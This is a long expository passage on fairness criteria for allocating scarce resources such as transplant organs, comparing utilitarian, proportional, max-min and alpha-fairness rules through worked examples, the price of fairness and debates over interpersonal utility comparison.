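Proportionality is a different idea from proportional fairness. In the study of fair division, an allocation among *n* people is proportional if each of them values their share at 1/*n* or more of their value for everything. Proportional fairness implies proportionality if utilities are never negative and the allocator could give everything to one person. If the allocator switches from the proportionally fair allocation, which gives person *i* utility *f*ᵢ, to giving person *i* everything, worth *V*ᵢ to them, nobody else can lose more than 100%. The percentage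 changes therefore add up to at least (*V*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)/*f*ᵢ − (*n* − 1). Proportional fairness requires this sum to be at most zero, so *f*ᵢ is at least *V*ᵢ/*n*. Chen's one-third chance is exactly this minimum.

The reverse doesn't hold. In the original example, the sick patient has at least 1 year out of a possible 2, and the healthy one at least 3 out of 5, whoever gets the organ. Every allocation that uses the organ is therefore proportional, so proportionality gives no basis for choosing between them.

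Some writers use the term "proportional fairness" differently. Singh (2020), in *Fairness criteria for allocating scarce resources*, applies it to sharing scarce vaccines among groups with different priorities, and defines it by comparing how well vaccinated the groups are rather than by percentage changes in utility.

### One organ, and patients with nothing to fall back on

With a single organ, a proportionally fair allocation often exists only as a lottery. Let *g* be the relative gain that the organ would bring a patient, so that *g* is 1 for the original sick patient, whose life would double, and 2/3 for the healthy one. Maximising the product gives the sick patient a chance of

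½ + ½ × (1/*g*(healthy) − 1/*g*(sick))

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is more than 1. For the original pair it comes to ½ + ½ × (1.5 − 1), or 75%. Giving the organ to one patient outright is fair only when the formula reaches 0 or 1, as it does in the four-day example. Two patients with the same forecasts always get 50%, so for them no certain allocation is ever fair.

An allocator who rejects a lottery can still choose the allocation with the larger product of utilities. In the original example, that gives the organ to the sick patient, since 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 5, although neither allocation passes the percentage test. Nash was comfortable with chance, and wrote that a fair bargain might be an agreement "to use a probability method to decide who is to gain". A transplant team that had to explain the draw to the losing patient's family might be less comfortable with it. With many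 organs, the lottery's probabilities become shares of the organs, which are easier to defend.

Proportional fairness cannot rank allocations when each one leaves someone with zero utility. Suppose ten patients need a liver, nine livers are available, and anyone who goes without will die at once. Whoever the allocator leaves out has a utility of zero, so the product of the patients' utilities is zero. It is also zero if the allocator throws all nine livers away. The percentage test fails as well, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

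A lottery removes the zeros, but it must give some chance to everyone who could gain anything, and that chance doesn't depend on how much they would gain. If two patients need the same heart and will die at once without it, each gets a 50% chance, even if one would live 20 years with it and the other a week.

A utility close to zero is almost as awkward as zero itself. If the sick patient in the four-day example would instead live 1 day without the organ and 5 days with it, she would still gain four days, but the organ would multiply her remaining life by five, and the formula would give her a 43% chance of getting it. The lottery would add less than two days to her expected life and take more than eleven years off the healthy patient's. A logarithm never gives anyone absolute priority, but the weight on a person's gains grows without limit as their utility falls towards zero.

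One repair is to add a small constant to every utility before taking the logarithm, which keeps the result finite when a utility is zero. Singh includes this form among several suitable functions. But even a small constant can change the allocation substantially. Adding 3 days to both patients' utilities cuts her chance from 43% to about 6%, and adding 10 days cuts it to zero. Choosing the constant therefore amounts to deciding how much a dying patient's last days should count, and that decision is better made openly.

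### Bargaining without bargainers

Bargaining strength is a doubtful guide to who should get an organ. Suppose two patients can divide 10 years of life between them. If both would have nothing without a deal, Nash's solution gives them 5 years each. If one has a cousin willing to donate a poorly matched kidney, worth 4 years, the solution maximizes (*u*₁ − 4) × *u*₂. That patient then gets 7 years and the other gets 3, so the patient who was already better off gets more. Risk aversion also reduces a patient's share. If neither has a fallback, but one dislikes risk so much that *x* years are worth only √*x* to them, that patient gets a third of the years. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other, and hospitals have even less reason to reward threats.

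Patients on a waiting list do not bargain with one another, and most never meet. Nash's bargaining model assumes two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences.

The usual reply is that proportional fairness can be justified without the bargaining story. Nash (1950), in a RAND Corporation paper also called *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two separate routes to a solution, one from axioms alone and the other from a model of the negotiation. Someone taking the first route can read the axioms as instructions to an impartial allocator, so that symmetry, which Nash explained as equal bargaining skill, becomes a ban on favouritism. One can also skip the axioms and accept the percentage test directly, on the view that losing a year matters more to someone who has two than to someone who has thirty.

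This reply answers the objection about strength, but it weakens the case for two of the axioms. Nash defended ignoring irrelevant alternatives by considering what two rational people would agree to. An allocator with nobody to persuade might reasonably care about the most each patient could have gained, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do. Invariance to scale made sense for preferences that have no common unit, but an allocator counting years of life has one. The disagreement point also loses its meaning when there is no negotiation to break down, so the allocator has to decide where zero lies. For the original two patients, that decision alone accounts for the difference between a 50% chance and a 75% chance.

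## How much total benefit each rule gives up

For the original two patients, giving the organ to the healthy one produces 6 expected years in total, the proportionally fair lottery produces 5.25, and max-min fairness produces 5. The *price of fairness* expresses such a loss as a share of the largest possible total:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest total

Proportional fairness therefore gives up 0.75/6, or 12.5%, of the maximum total benefit, and max-min fairness gives up 1/6, or about 17%. Normalised max-min fairness gives up less than either, about 9%, because the sick patient gets only a 56% chance.

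These figures depend a good deal on the baseline, because counting years that patients would have had without any organ can make a fair rule's percentage loss look smaller. Four of the 6 years are of this kind. If the allocator counts only the years that the organ adds, the most it can add is 2. Proportional fairness then becomes a coin toss, which adds 1.5 years on average and gives up 25% of the possible gain. Max-min fairness equalises the expected gains at two-thirds of a year each and gives up 33%.

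### The worst case for n people

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the measure in 2011 and asked how high the price can go, as Cao and colleagues recount. Suppose *n* people share a resource, the utility set is convex, and each person could reach the same maximum utility if the others didn't count. Then the price is at most

- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for max-min fairness

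Cao and colleagues later found the exact worst case for proportional fairness, which is slightly lower for most values of *n*.

| People | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Losses this large arise when some people are much cheaper to help than others. Suppose 100 patients could each gain up to one QALY, with benefit proportional to spending. Ten of them each need a tenth of the budget to gain the full QALY, and the other 90 each need the whole budget. The utilitarian rule treats the ten cheap patients and produces 10 QALYs. Proportional fairness gives every patient a hundredth of the budget, so the cheap patients gain 0.1 QALYs each and the expensive ones 0.01. The total is 1.9 QALYs, 81% less than under the utilitarian rule.

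Max-min fairness does worst with a different mix, in which 50 patients each need 1% of the budget to gain one QALY and the other 50 each need all of it. The largest possible total is 50.5 QALYs, because half the budget fully treats the first group and the other half buys half a QALY for someone in the second. Max-min fairness gives everyone about 0.02 QALYs, for a total just under 2.

The max-min bound has a short proof. Set everyone's maximum utility to 1. Let *S* be the largest possible total, and let *u*ᵢ be what person *i* gets in the allocation that reaches it. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for that allocation and, for each person, a fraction 1 − *u*ᵢ of a ticket that gives them their maximum. There are *n* + 1 − *S* tickets, so each person's expected utility is at least (*u*ᵢ + 1 − *u*ᵢ)/(*n* + 1 − *S*) = 1/(*n* + 1 − *S*). Max-min fairness must do at least as well for the worst-off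 person, so its total is at least *n*/(*n* + 1 − *S*). As a share of *S*, this is smallest when *S* = (*n* + 1)/2, where it equals 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

For proportional fairness, start from the percentage test. If *f*ᵢ are the fair utilities, the test amounts to requiring that the ratios *u*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ add up to at most *n* for every possible allocation. Apply it to the allocation with the largest total, *S*, and split the fair total into two parts:

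- The sum of *u*ᵢ*f*ᵢ is at least *S*²/*n*. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of *u*ᵢ*f*ᵢ times the sum of *u*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ is at least *S*².
- The sum of (1 − *u*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ is at least (*n* − *S*)/*n*, because proportional fairness guarantees each person at least 1/*n* of their maximum.

Adding the parts and dividing by *S* gives a share of at least (*S* + *n*/*S* − 1)/*n*. This bound is smallest when *S* = √*n*, where it equals (2√*n* − 1)/*n*.

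With two people, √*n* is about 1.41, so the worst case in this proof would have one person at their maximum and the other at 41% of theirs. The second person would have to need a small share of the budget in one half of the calculation and a larger share for the same benefit in the other. Cao and colleagues require each person's need to be the same throughout, which lowers the bound from 8.6% to (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%. In their worst case, scaled to years, either of two patients could live 10 years, but the first needs 73% of the budget for that and the second needs all of it. The largest total is 12.7 years, 10 for the first patient and 2.7 for the second. Proportional fairness splits the budget evenly, giving them 6.8 and 5 years, or 11.8 in total. When √*n* is a whole number, as it is for 100 people, the proof's worst case doesn't require anyone's need to change, so the 2011 bound is already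 exact.

Both proofs need convexity. The max-min proof uses a lottery, which the allocator must be allowed to hold, and without convexity a proportionally fair allocation may not exist. Suppose two patients will die at once without a liver. Either would live 10 years with the whole organ, but a bad split would give each of them only a month. If the allocator can't use a lottery, max-min fairness and maximising the product of utilities both split the liver. This loses 98% of the total benefit, far above the table's 11%. A coin toss would give each patient an expected 5 years without reducing total benefit. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) note in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* that randomising over allocations always makes the set of expected utilities convex. The bounds therefore apply to averages over many draws or many patients, and any single transplant can fall outside them.

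### When some patients could gain much more than others

The table also assumes that everyone's maximum utility is the same. Bertsimas and colleagues regard this case as especially important because analysts commonly rescale utilities before comparing them. For QALYs, rescaling changes what the price of fairness measures. If one patient could live at most 2 years and another at most 5, losing a tenth of the maximum means losing 0.2 years for the first and 0.5 years for the second. The 6.7% ceiling would then limit the loss in the sum of patients' fractions of their maximums, but not necessarily the loss in total years.

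Suppose two patients will both die at once without a heart, and would live 5 years and 2 years with it. If only one heart is available, proportional fairness gives each a 50% chance of getting it. The expected total is then 3.5 years instead of 5, a loss of 30%. By Cao and colleagues' formula for unequal maxima, 30% is also the most that proportional fairness can lose for any two people whose maximum benefits are 5 and 2 years. Allocating one heart between two such patients is likewise the worst case whenever one maximum is more than about 1.6 times the other.

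If one patient would live 20 years and the other a week, the coin toss gives up almost half the total. If ten patients need one heart, and one would live 20 years while the other nine would live a week, each gets a 10% chance and about 90% of the total is lost. With *n* people, the largest possible loss approaches 1 − 1/*n* as one person's maximum benefit comes to dominate. It can't go higher, because proportional fairness and normalised max-min fairness both give everyone at least 1/*n* of their maximum. Cao and colleagues calculate that for nine people, as the maxima diverge, the largest possible loss rises from 44% to 89% under proportional fairness and from 64% to 89% under normalised max-min fairness.

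Plain max-min fairness has no such protection. In the four-day example, it chooses a total of 4.01 years over one of 31, giving up 87% of the possible benefit with only two patients. Proportional fairness gives the organ to the healthy patient in that example and gives up no benefit.

An unusually small maximum utility matters much less than an unusually large one. If eight of nine people have the same maximum and the ninth person's shrinks towards zero, the largest share of total benefit that proportional fairness can give up rises only from 44% to 48%. This helps because, as Cao and colleagues point out, such small maxima may be hard to estimate accurately. An error about the patient who could gain most would be far more serious.

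### Alpha-fairness

An allocator who finds one rule too costly and another too harsh can choose something in between. *Alpha-fairness* is the family mentioned earlier, which runs from the utilitarian rule at α = 0 through proportional fairness at α = 1 towards max-min fairness. The allocator maximises the sum over all people of

- *u*^(1−α)/(1 − α), if α is not 1
- log *u*, if α is 1

Bertsimas and colleagues trace the scheme to Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality in 1970, which adapted a theory of how individuals dislike risk.

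For the original two patients and α = ½, the allocator maximises 2√(1 + *p*) + 2√(5 − 2*p*). The slope is zero when 1/√(1 + *p*) = 2/√(5 − 2*p*). Squaring and rearranging gives 5 − 2*p* = 4(1 + *p*), so *p* is 1/6, the 17% chance given earlier. The total is 5.83 years, 2.8% less than the maximum. For any α, the slope is zero where the healthy patient's utility is 2^(1/α) times the sick patient's. In this example, that ratio falls from 5 when the sick patient has no chance of the organ to 1.5 when she is certain to get it. She therefore has no chance when α is below about 0.43 and is certain to get the organ when α is above about 1.7.

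Bertsimas and colleagues extend the worst-case bounds to every α. With equal maximum utilities, the price is at most 1 minus the smallest value of

(*x*^(1+1/α) + *n* − *x*) / (*x*^(1+1/α) + (*n* − *x*)*x*)

as *x* runs from 1 to *n*. Setting α to 1, or letting it grow without limit, gives back the 2011 bounds. For 100 people the ceiling is 64% at α = ½, 81% at α = 1, 90% at α = 2 and 96% for max-min fairness. They also constructed examples that come very close to these ceilings, with an average gap of half a percentage point.

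They also ask how much the worst-off person loses when the allocator uses a smaller α instead of max-min fairness, and call this loss the *price of efficiency*. For proportional fairness it can reach 1 − (2*n* − 1)/*n*², which is 25% for two people and 98% for 100. The 98% loss occurs, for example, when 99 patients each need 1% of the budget for a full QALY and the last patient needs all of it. Proportional fairness gives everyone 1% of the budget, so 99 patients get a full QALY and the last gets 0.01. Max-min fairness would give everyone about half a QALY. Most people would probably accept the last patient's 98% loss, since the total is 99 QALYs instead of 50.

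Bertsimas and colleagues tested the family of rules on American air traffic. When bad weather closes runways, the aviation authority has to ration landing and take-off slots. They measured each airline's utility as its reduction in delay compared with the existing practice of following the original schedule. Their model covered four airlines and about 4,000 flights a day. For 13 May 2005, the utilitarian schedule saved 4,230 minutes of delay in total but saved one airline nothing. Proportional fairness saved 3,952.5 minutes, 6.6% less than the utilitarian schedule, and max-min fairness saved 3,870 minutes, 8.5% less. The ceilings on these losses for four parties are 25% and 36% respectively.

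Counting passengers' delays instead of flights' delays raised the share of total benefit lost under the two rules to 23% and 31%. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so their possible savings were larger. The worst-case losses also rise, to about 37% and 53%. Actual losses were therefore well below the worst case when the airlines were alike, but much closer to it when they differed.

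They nevertheless recommend choosing α from the worst case, because airlines would quarrel over which past days to use as evidence, and a choice made once can apply to every later decision. This caution can sacrifice fairness unnecessarily. A manager willing to lose at most 20% would use the worst-case curve to pick an α of about 0.5, although full max-min fairness would have stayed well within that limit on that day in May.

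### A threshold measured in years

Alpha has no natural unit, so a committee would struggle to explain why it chose 1 and not 1.5. In *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Hooker and H. P. Williams prefer the threshold Δ that Alan Williams and Cookson had proposed. They cite evidence that most people favour helping the worst-off in health, but think it unreasonable to continue when this takes too much from everyone else. Their rule therefore switches from max-min fairness to total benefit once two people's utilities differ by more than Δ.

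Adding Δ to the max-min part of the score makes it equal the total when the gap is exactly Δ, so the score doesn't jump there. For two people, the score is never below the total and never more than Δ above it, so the allocation with the best score has a total at most Δ below the largest possible one. Δ is measured in the same years or QALYs as the utilities. If Δ is 2.5 years, the sick patient gets the organ in the original example, and the total is 1 year below the largest possible. In the four-day example, the healthy patient gets it and the rule gives up nothing, while plain max-min fairness would give up almost 27 years.

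In the original example, though, the rule raises the sick patient's chance of the organ from 0% to 100% as Δ passes 2 years, and the loss in total benefit jumps from zero to 17%. Allowing a lottery doesn't prevent this. As her chance rises, the score falls in the utilitarian range and climbs in the max-min range, so the best chance to give her is always 0% or 100%. Two committees that set Δ at 1.9 and 2.1 years would give the organ to different patients, whereas a small change in α shifts the lottery odds only slightly.

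Hooker and Williams suggest setting Δ by trial. The committee computes the allocations for typical scenarios under several values of Δ, the people affected say which they prefer, and the committee applies the most popular or least objectionable value to every later decision. They also extend the rule to many people and write it in a form that standard optimisation software can handle. The software takes a few seconds to allocate a health budget among a thousand or more groups of patients.

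### Typical losses

Worst cases are a poor guide to the usual loss. Cao and colleagues cite measurements for particular systems, including the American heart list and kidney exchange. On the heart list, proportional fairness gave up less total benefit than max-min fairness. In kidney exchange, where incompatible pairs of patients and living donors swap kidneys, the loss in the standard model was small. Glazner and Leshem (2026), in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, study theoretically what happens when utilities are random.

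In one model, *N* people share *K* indivisible goods, with at least as many goods as people. Each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The allocator follows max-min fairness and may give a person more than one good.

With *N* people and *N* goods, each person can be linked to every good worth at least a chosen threshold to them. Everyone can have at least the threshold value exactly when the links allow a complete matching of people to goods. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in the 1960s that a large random network of this kind almost certainly has a complete matching if the probability of each link is slightly above (ln *N*)/*N*, and almost certainly has none if it is slightly below. The max-min rule therefore gives the worst-off person a good near the top (ln *N*)/*N* of the distribution, which is roughly the top 4.6% for 100 people.

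The utilitarian rule gives each good to the person who values it most, and that person's value is typically in about the top 1/*N* of the distribution. If extreme values are rare enough, the values achieved under the utilitarian and max-min rules get closer in relative terms as *N* grows, and the price of max-min fairness tends to zero. Glazner and Leshem prove this for bounded distributions and for many standard ones with light tails, such as the exponential, including when there are several goods per person. They also prove it for a fixed number of people and a growing number of goods, provided that the values have a finite variance. In that case the allocator can give each good to the person who values it most, and everyone's total will be nearly the same.

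The loss from max-min fairness shrinks slowly as the number of people grows. If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the worst-off person gets about ln *N* − ln ln *N*, and the average under the utilitarian rule is about ln *N* + 0.58. For 100 people these come to 3.1 and 5.2, so max-min fairness could still give up as much as about 41% of the total benefit. For a million people they are 11.2 and 14.4, and the loss could be 22%. Simulations in the paper also show the relevant ratio approaching one slowly. Even 41% is far below the 96% that max-min fairness can give up for 100 people in the worst case.

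Transplant waiting lists violate both of the model's main assumptions. There are far fewer organs than patients, so every allocation without a lottery leaves someone with nothing. Values are also not independent. A 25-year-old would gain more years than a 75-year-old from almost any kidney, and a patient whose antibodies rule out most donors has low values for nearly all kidneys. The model has no patients who are consistently hard to help, and such patients caused the large losses of total benefit in the budget examples. Glazner and Leshem leave unequal and dependent utilities to later work, along with heavy-tailed distributions when the number of goods grows in proportion to the number of people.

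## What each rule must know about people's utilities

Every price of fairness so far has been calculated by taking people's utilities as given. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis assume that the decision maker knows everyone's preferences completely. No transplant service knows this much, but it may not need to. An allocator can follow a rule without knowing a particular fact about people's utilities if changing that fact never changes what the rule chooses. The two-patient example can show which facts each rule needs.

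### The same two patients on four scales

The sick patient will live 1 year without the organ and 2 with it, and the healthy patient will live 3 years without it and 5 with it. An allocator could turn these forecasts into utilities by counting total years, or by counting only the years that the organ adds. The allocator could also count each of the healthy patient's years as a quarter of one of the sick patient's, perhaps because the healthy patient has a severe disability unrelated to the failing organ. Or the count could start on the day both patients joined the waiting list, say three years ago, which adds 3 to every total. The table gives the sick patient's chance of getting the organ on each scale if a lottery is allowed.

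| Rule | Total years | Years gained | Healthy patient's years at a quarter | Three years added to both | What the allocator must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Everyone's gains, in a common unit |
| Max-min | 100% | 67% | 17% | 100% | Who is worse off than whom |
| Proportional | 75% | 50% | 75% | 0% | Each person's baseline, and ratios within that person's own utilities |
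| Normalised max-min | 56% | 50% | 56% | 44% | Each person's baseline, and each utility as a share of that person's maximum |

The utilitarian rule depends only on gains. Chen and Hooker set up a triage problem in which a patient has *a* QALYs without treatment and *a* + *b* with it. An allocator maximising the total can ignore every *a*, because patients have those years whoever gets treated, but the *b*s must all be in the same unit. If each of the healthy patient's two extra years counts as a quarter of a year, they add up to half a year, which is less than the sick patient's one, so the organ goes to the sick patient instead.

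Max-min fairness compares patients' levels of utility. Adding three years to both patients leaves her behind him, so nothing changes. Cutting his years to a quarter brings him down to about her level. The lottery then equalises 1 + *p* and (5 − 2*p*)/4, so *p* = 1/6 and each patient gets about 1.17. Counting only gains also changes who is worse off, because it takes 1 year off her total and 3 off his.

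Without a lottery, max-min fairness needs only the order of the patients' utilities. Replacing every utility with its logarithm or its square would leave the lowest one the lowest. With a lottery, the rule also needs the spacing between utilities, because expected utilities are averages, which depend on that spacing. If utility is the square root of years gained rather than the years themselves, the two patients keep their order, but her chance of getting the organ falls from 67% to 59%.

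Under proportional fairness, her chance stays at 75% if each of his years counts a quarter as much, as Nash's axiom of invariance to scale requires. But if both patients' utilities also include three years they have already lived, which no allocation can affect, the product of their utilities is (4 + *p*)(8 − 2*p*), or 32 − 2*p*², where *p* is her chance. This is largest when *p* is 0, so her chance falls from 75% to zero.

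Other members of the alpha-fairness family need the common unit as well as the baseline. Multiplying someone's utility by *b* multiplies that person's term in the sum by *b*^(1−α), which equals 1 for every *b* only if α is 1. At α = ½, counting each of the healthy patient's years as a quarter of a year raises the sick patient's chance from 17% to 100%. The threshold Δ requires even more, because a gap of 2.5 years is meaningful only if the unit has a fixed size.

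### With one organ, the gains cancel

When utility means gain and there is a single organ, an allocator following proportional fairness needs to know almost nothing. Suppose *n* patients could use it, patient *i* would gain *g*ᵢ years, and the lottery gives that patient a chance *p*ᵢ. The expected gains are *p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, and their product is

(*g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ) × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

The allocator controls only the second bracket. The chances add up to at most 1, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. Everyone therefore gets a 1/*n* chance, however much each would gain.

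The percentage test confirms it. If some other lottery gives patient *i* a chance *q*ᵢ, the relative change in that patient's expected gain is

(*q*ᵢ*g*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ/*n*) ÷ (*g*ᵢ/*n*) = *nq*ᵢ − 1

Over all *n* patients, these add up to zero if the other lottery always uses the organ and to less than zero if it sometimes wastes it, so the total is never positive.

The same cancellation happens with *k* identical organs, which give each of *n* patients a chance of *k*/*n*. It also happens under normalised max-min fairness, because a patient's expected gain as a share of the largest possible gain is *p*ᵢ.

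So the allocator doesn't need survival forecasts and only has to know which patients would benefit at all. But a patient whom doctors wrongly rule out loses their whole chance in the lottery.

To distinguish between patients in this setting, an allocator has to use the weights in weighted proportional fairness. Patient *i*'s chance is then *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. If the weights are years on the waiting list, and one patient has waited six years and the other two, their chances are 75% and 25%. The committee still compares people when it chooses the weights.

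### A good organ and a marginal one

Ratios start to matter when there is a choice of organs. Suppose two kidneys, one good and one marginal, become available together for a young patient and an old patient. The young patient would gain 10 years from the good kidney or 4 from the marginal one, and the old patient would gain 5 or 4.

If the young patient gets the good kidney, the young patient gains 10 and the old patient gains 4. Under the opposite assignment, the young patient gains 4 and the old patient gains 5. Switching to the second assignment would reduce the young patient's gain by 60% and raise the old patient's by 25%, so under proportional fairness the young patient should get the good kidney. A lottery can't improve on this. If the young patient gets the good kidney with probability *q*, the product of expected gains is (4 + 6*q*)(5 − *q*), whose slope, 26 − 12*q*, is positive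 for every *q* from 0 to 1.

Suppose the doctors underestimate how long the good kidney would last in the young patient, and put that patient's gains at 5 and 4. The two patients' estimated gains are then the same. The product becomes (4 + *q*)(5 − *q*), which is largest at *q* = ½, so the allocator tosses a coin. If the true figures are still 10 and 4, the young patient expects 7 years from the coin toss and the old one 4.5, for a total of 11.5 instead of 14.

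| Rule, applied to years gained | Young patient's chance of the good kidney, gains 10 or 4 | Same, gains misjudged as 5 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100% | Any chance gives the same total |
| Proportional | 100% | 50% |
| Normalised max-min | 75% | 50% |
| Max-min | 14% | 50% |

Some mistakes do not change the proportionally fair choice. If the doctors halve both of the young patient's figures, to 5 and 2, the choice stays the same because the good kidney is still worth two and a half times the marginal one. The estimate for the good kidney also doesn't have to be very accurate. If the other three figures are right, the young patient gets it for certain as long as the doctors forecast at least 5⅓ years, so a forecast of 6, which is 40% too low, would not change the result. Below 5⅓ the chance falls quickly, reaching 50% at 5 years and zero at 4.8.

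Max-min fairness, by contrast, gives the old patient the good kidney about six times out of seven, so that both patients expect about 4.9 years. To do this, the allocator has to compare a young person's years and an old person's years on one scale. Economists have long disputed whether anyone can do that, and the examples so far have hidden the dispute by measuring both patients' utilities in years.

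### What is left if nobody can compare

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, traces modern doubt about comparing different people's utilities to the British economist Lionel Robbins, who asserted in the 1930s that such comparisons are meaningless. An observer can record that one person chooses a heart over a kidney and another a kidney over a heart, but no choice either of them makes shows which one cares more.

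D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, consider a planner who must rank the possible allocations whatever people's utilities turn out to be. They require that the ranking of any two allocations depend only on people's utilities in those two, and that an allocation rank higher if someone gains and nobody loses. If Robbins is right and utilities can't be compared between people, Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which the same person's preferences settle every conflict. Measuring how strong each person's preferences are doesn't help, because comparing the sizes of two of a person's gains takes at least three allocations, and the planner may look at only two at a time.

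Suppose next that gains are comparable between people but levels are not, so everyone's utility has the same unit but each person's zero is arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers add that names must not matter, and prove that the utilitarian rule is the only one left. For two people, suppose the allocation is (2, 3) if the sick patient gets the organ and (1, 5) if the healthy patient does. Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from the sick patient's figures and 3 from the healthy patient's without changing the ranking, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 2). Names don't matter, so (1, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 1), and (0, 2) is better than that. The healthy patient therefore gets the organ, and the same argument gives it to him whenever his gain is larger.

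If levels are comparable but gains are not, adding utilities makes no sense. We can stretch or squeeze the common scale in any way that preserves order, for example by replacing 5 with 3.5. This changes the totals for (2, 3) and (1, 5) from 5 and 6 to 5 and 4.5, which reverses their ranking, but leaves the lowest figure in each allocation unchanged. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that only max-min fairness (in its lexicographic form) remains if the planner also disregards the level of anyone who is indifferent between all the options and rejects the mirror-image rule, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

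D'Aspremont and Gevers argue that, once one allows comparisons between people at all, max-min fairness has no real informational advantage, even though it requires the allocator to know only who is worse off. Transplantation supports their view, because doctors tell which of two patients is worse off by forecasting how long each will live with and without the organ, and they can use the same forecasts to work out how much each would gain.

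Proportional fairness requires a third kind of information, a fixed baseline for each person with a separate unit for each. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) shows that, when utilities are positive, an allocator with only this information must rank allocations by a product of utilities, each raised to some fixed power. This assumes that the ranking is continuous and that an improvement for everyone always counts as an improvement. Treating people alike makes the powers equal, which gives the product that Nash maximised. The two-person argument is the same as the one for the sum, with division in place of subtraction. Because each person has a separate unit, the healthy patient's figures can be divided by 3, which turns (2, 3) and (1, 5) into (2, 1) and (1, 1.67). By symmetry (2, 1) is as good as (1, 2), which beats (1, 1.67), so the sick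 patient gets the organ. Without a lottery, then, the same two allocations and the same demand for equal treatment give the organ to different patients, depending only on whether people share a common unit or a common zero.

The theorem requires utilities to be positive. If they can also be negative, because a transplant might leave someone below the baseline, Weymark and Tsui find that only dictatorship is left. If they can be zero, no continuous ranking of this kind always counts a gain for one person, with no loss to anyone else, as an improvement. This happens in the earlier example of nine livers for ten dying patients, where the product is zero whether or not the surgeons use the livers.

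Proportional fairness only partly avoids interpersonal comparison, although people sometimes recommend it for that reason. Chen and Hooker remark that the arguments for it rest on a strong assumption of noncomparability. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out that when each person's utility has its own unit but a fixed zero, something is still comparable between people, because nobody's zero can move freely. If "death now" is zero for both patients, the allocator has judged that being dead now is in some sense the same position for each. If life without a transplant is zero, the allocator treats a patient with one year left and a patient with three years left as having equivalent starting points.

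Nash avoided the need for a common zero of utility by measuring each person's gain from the disagreement point, here the status quo. The planner then can't compare two allocations using only people's utilities in those two, because the comparison also depends on their utilities in the status quo.

### Replies to Robbins

Sen answered that some comparisons are obvious. Roberts quotes his example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome nobody could seriously suppose to be larger than the combined losses of all the other Romans. Sen proposed a middle course between full comparison and none, in which we specify how far the exchange rate between two people's utilities could plausibly vary, and rank two allocations only if their order is the same at every rate in that range.

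The utilitarian allocator prefers the healthy patient as long as a year of his life counts for more than half as much as a year of hers. A committee confident that this ratio lies between two-thirds and three-halves can choose him without settling on an exact figure. In the four-day example, a year of hers would have to be worth 2,700 of his to change the choice, so practically any committee could agree. If the range for the original pair runs from a quarter to one, Sen's method gives no answer, but someone must still receive the organ.

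Roberts describes a bolder alternative of estimating the missing information and maximising the expected total. The result can depend on which patient's years serve as the unit, even when the committee's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the committee thinks a year for the healthy patient is equally likely to be worth as much as a year for the sick patient or a quarter as much. Each of his years is then worth 0.625 of hers on average. His two extra years count for 1.25 of hers, which is more than the one year she would gain, so he gets the organ. But if the committee uses his years as the unit, a year of hers is worth either one or four of his, or 2.5 on average. That exceeds his gain of 2, so she gets the organ.

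Even a complete ranking of gains may not be enough. In the earlier example, Aisha needed a heart, Boris a kidney, and Chen both. The committee might be sure that Chen would gain more than Aisha and more than Boris, but not whether Chen would gain more than the two of them together. Roberts proves that if a planner may use only the ranking of gains between the two allocations at issue, the rules that meet the usual conditions count two people equally and ignore everyone else. An allocator needs to know the sizes of the gains, which it can find by comparing them with many other gains or with some outside yardstick.

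Harsanyi, the utilitarian who attacked max-min fairness with the pneumonia example, thought people could compare each other's utilities by imagination. An impartial observer pictures having an equal chance of being any of the people concerned, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances, and chooses as a rational gambler would. Harsanyi also proved that if each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

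This has impressed many people because the premises yield a sum without mentioning adding one person's utility to another's. But multiplying the healthy patient's utility by four and dividing his weight by four leaves the ranking unchanged, so the theorem can't determine whether his years count fully or at a quarter. Sen objected along these lines. As Mongin (1994) quotes him, a proper axiomatisation of utilitarianism would have to permit "independent formulation of individual utilities" and keep the weights the same when those utilities change. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) agree that Harsanyi's model gives an observer no indication of which scales are comparable. The imaginative exercise would identify those scales only if everyone who tried it reached the same answer. Harsanyi believed that people would, once stripped of their personal characteristics, and d'Aspremont and Gevers leave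 readers to decide whether that is plausible.

Another objection, from the economist Peter Diamond, applies directly to organ allocation. If there is one unit of benefit to allocate between identical twins, giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin for it have the same expected total, so Harsanyi's sum ranks them equally. Many people would call the coin toss fairer. An allocator who applies either proportional or max-min fairness to expected utilities would choose the toss.

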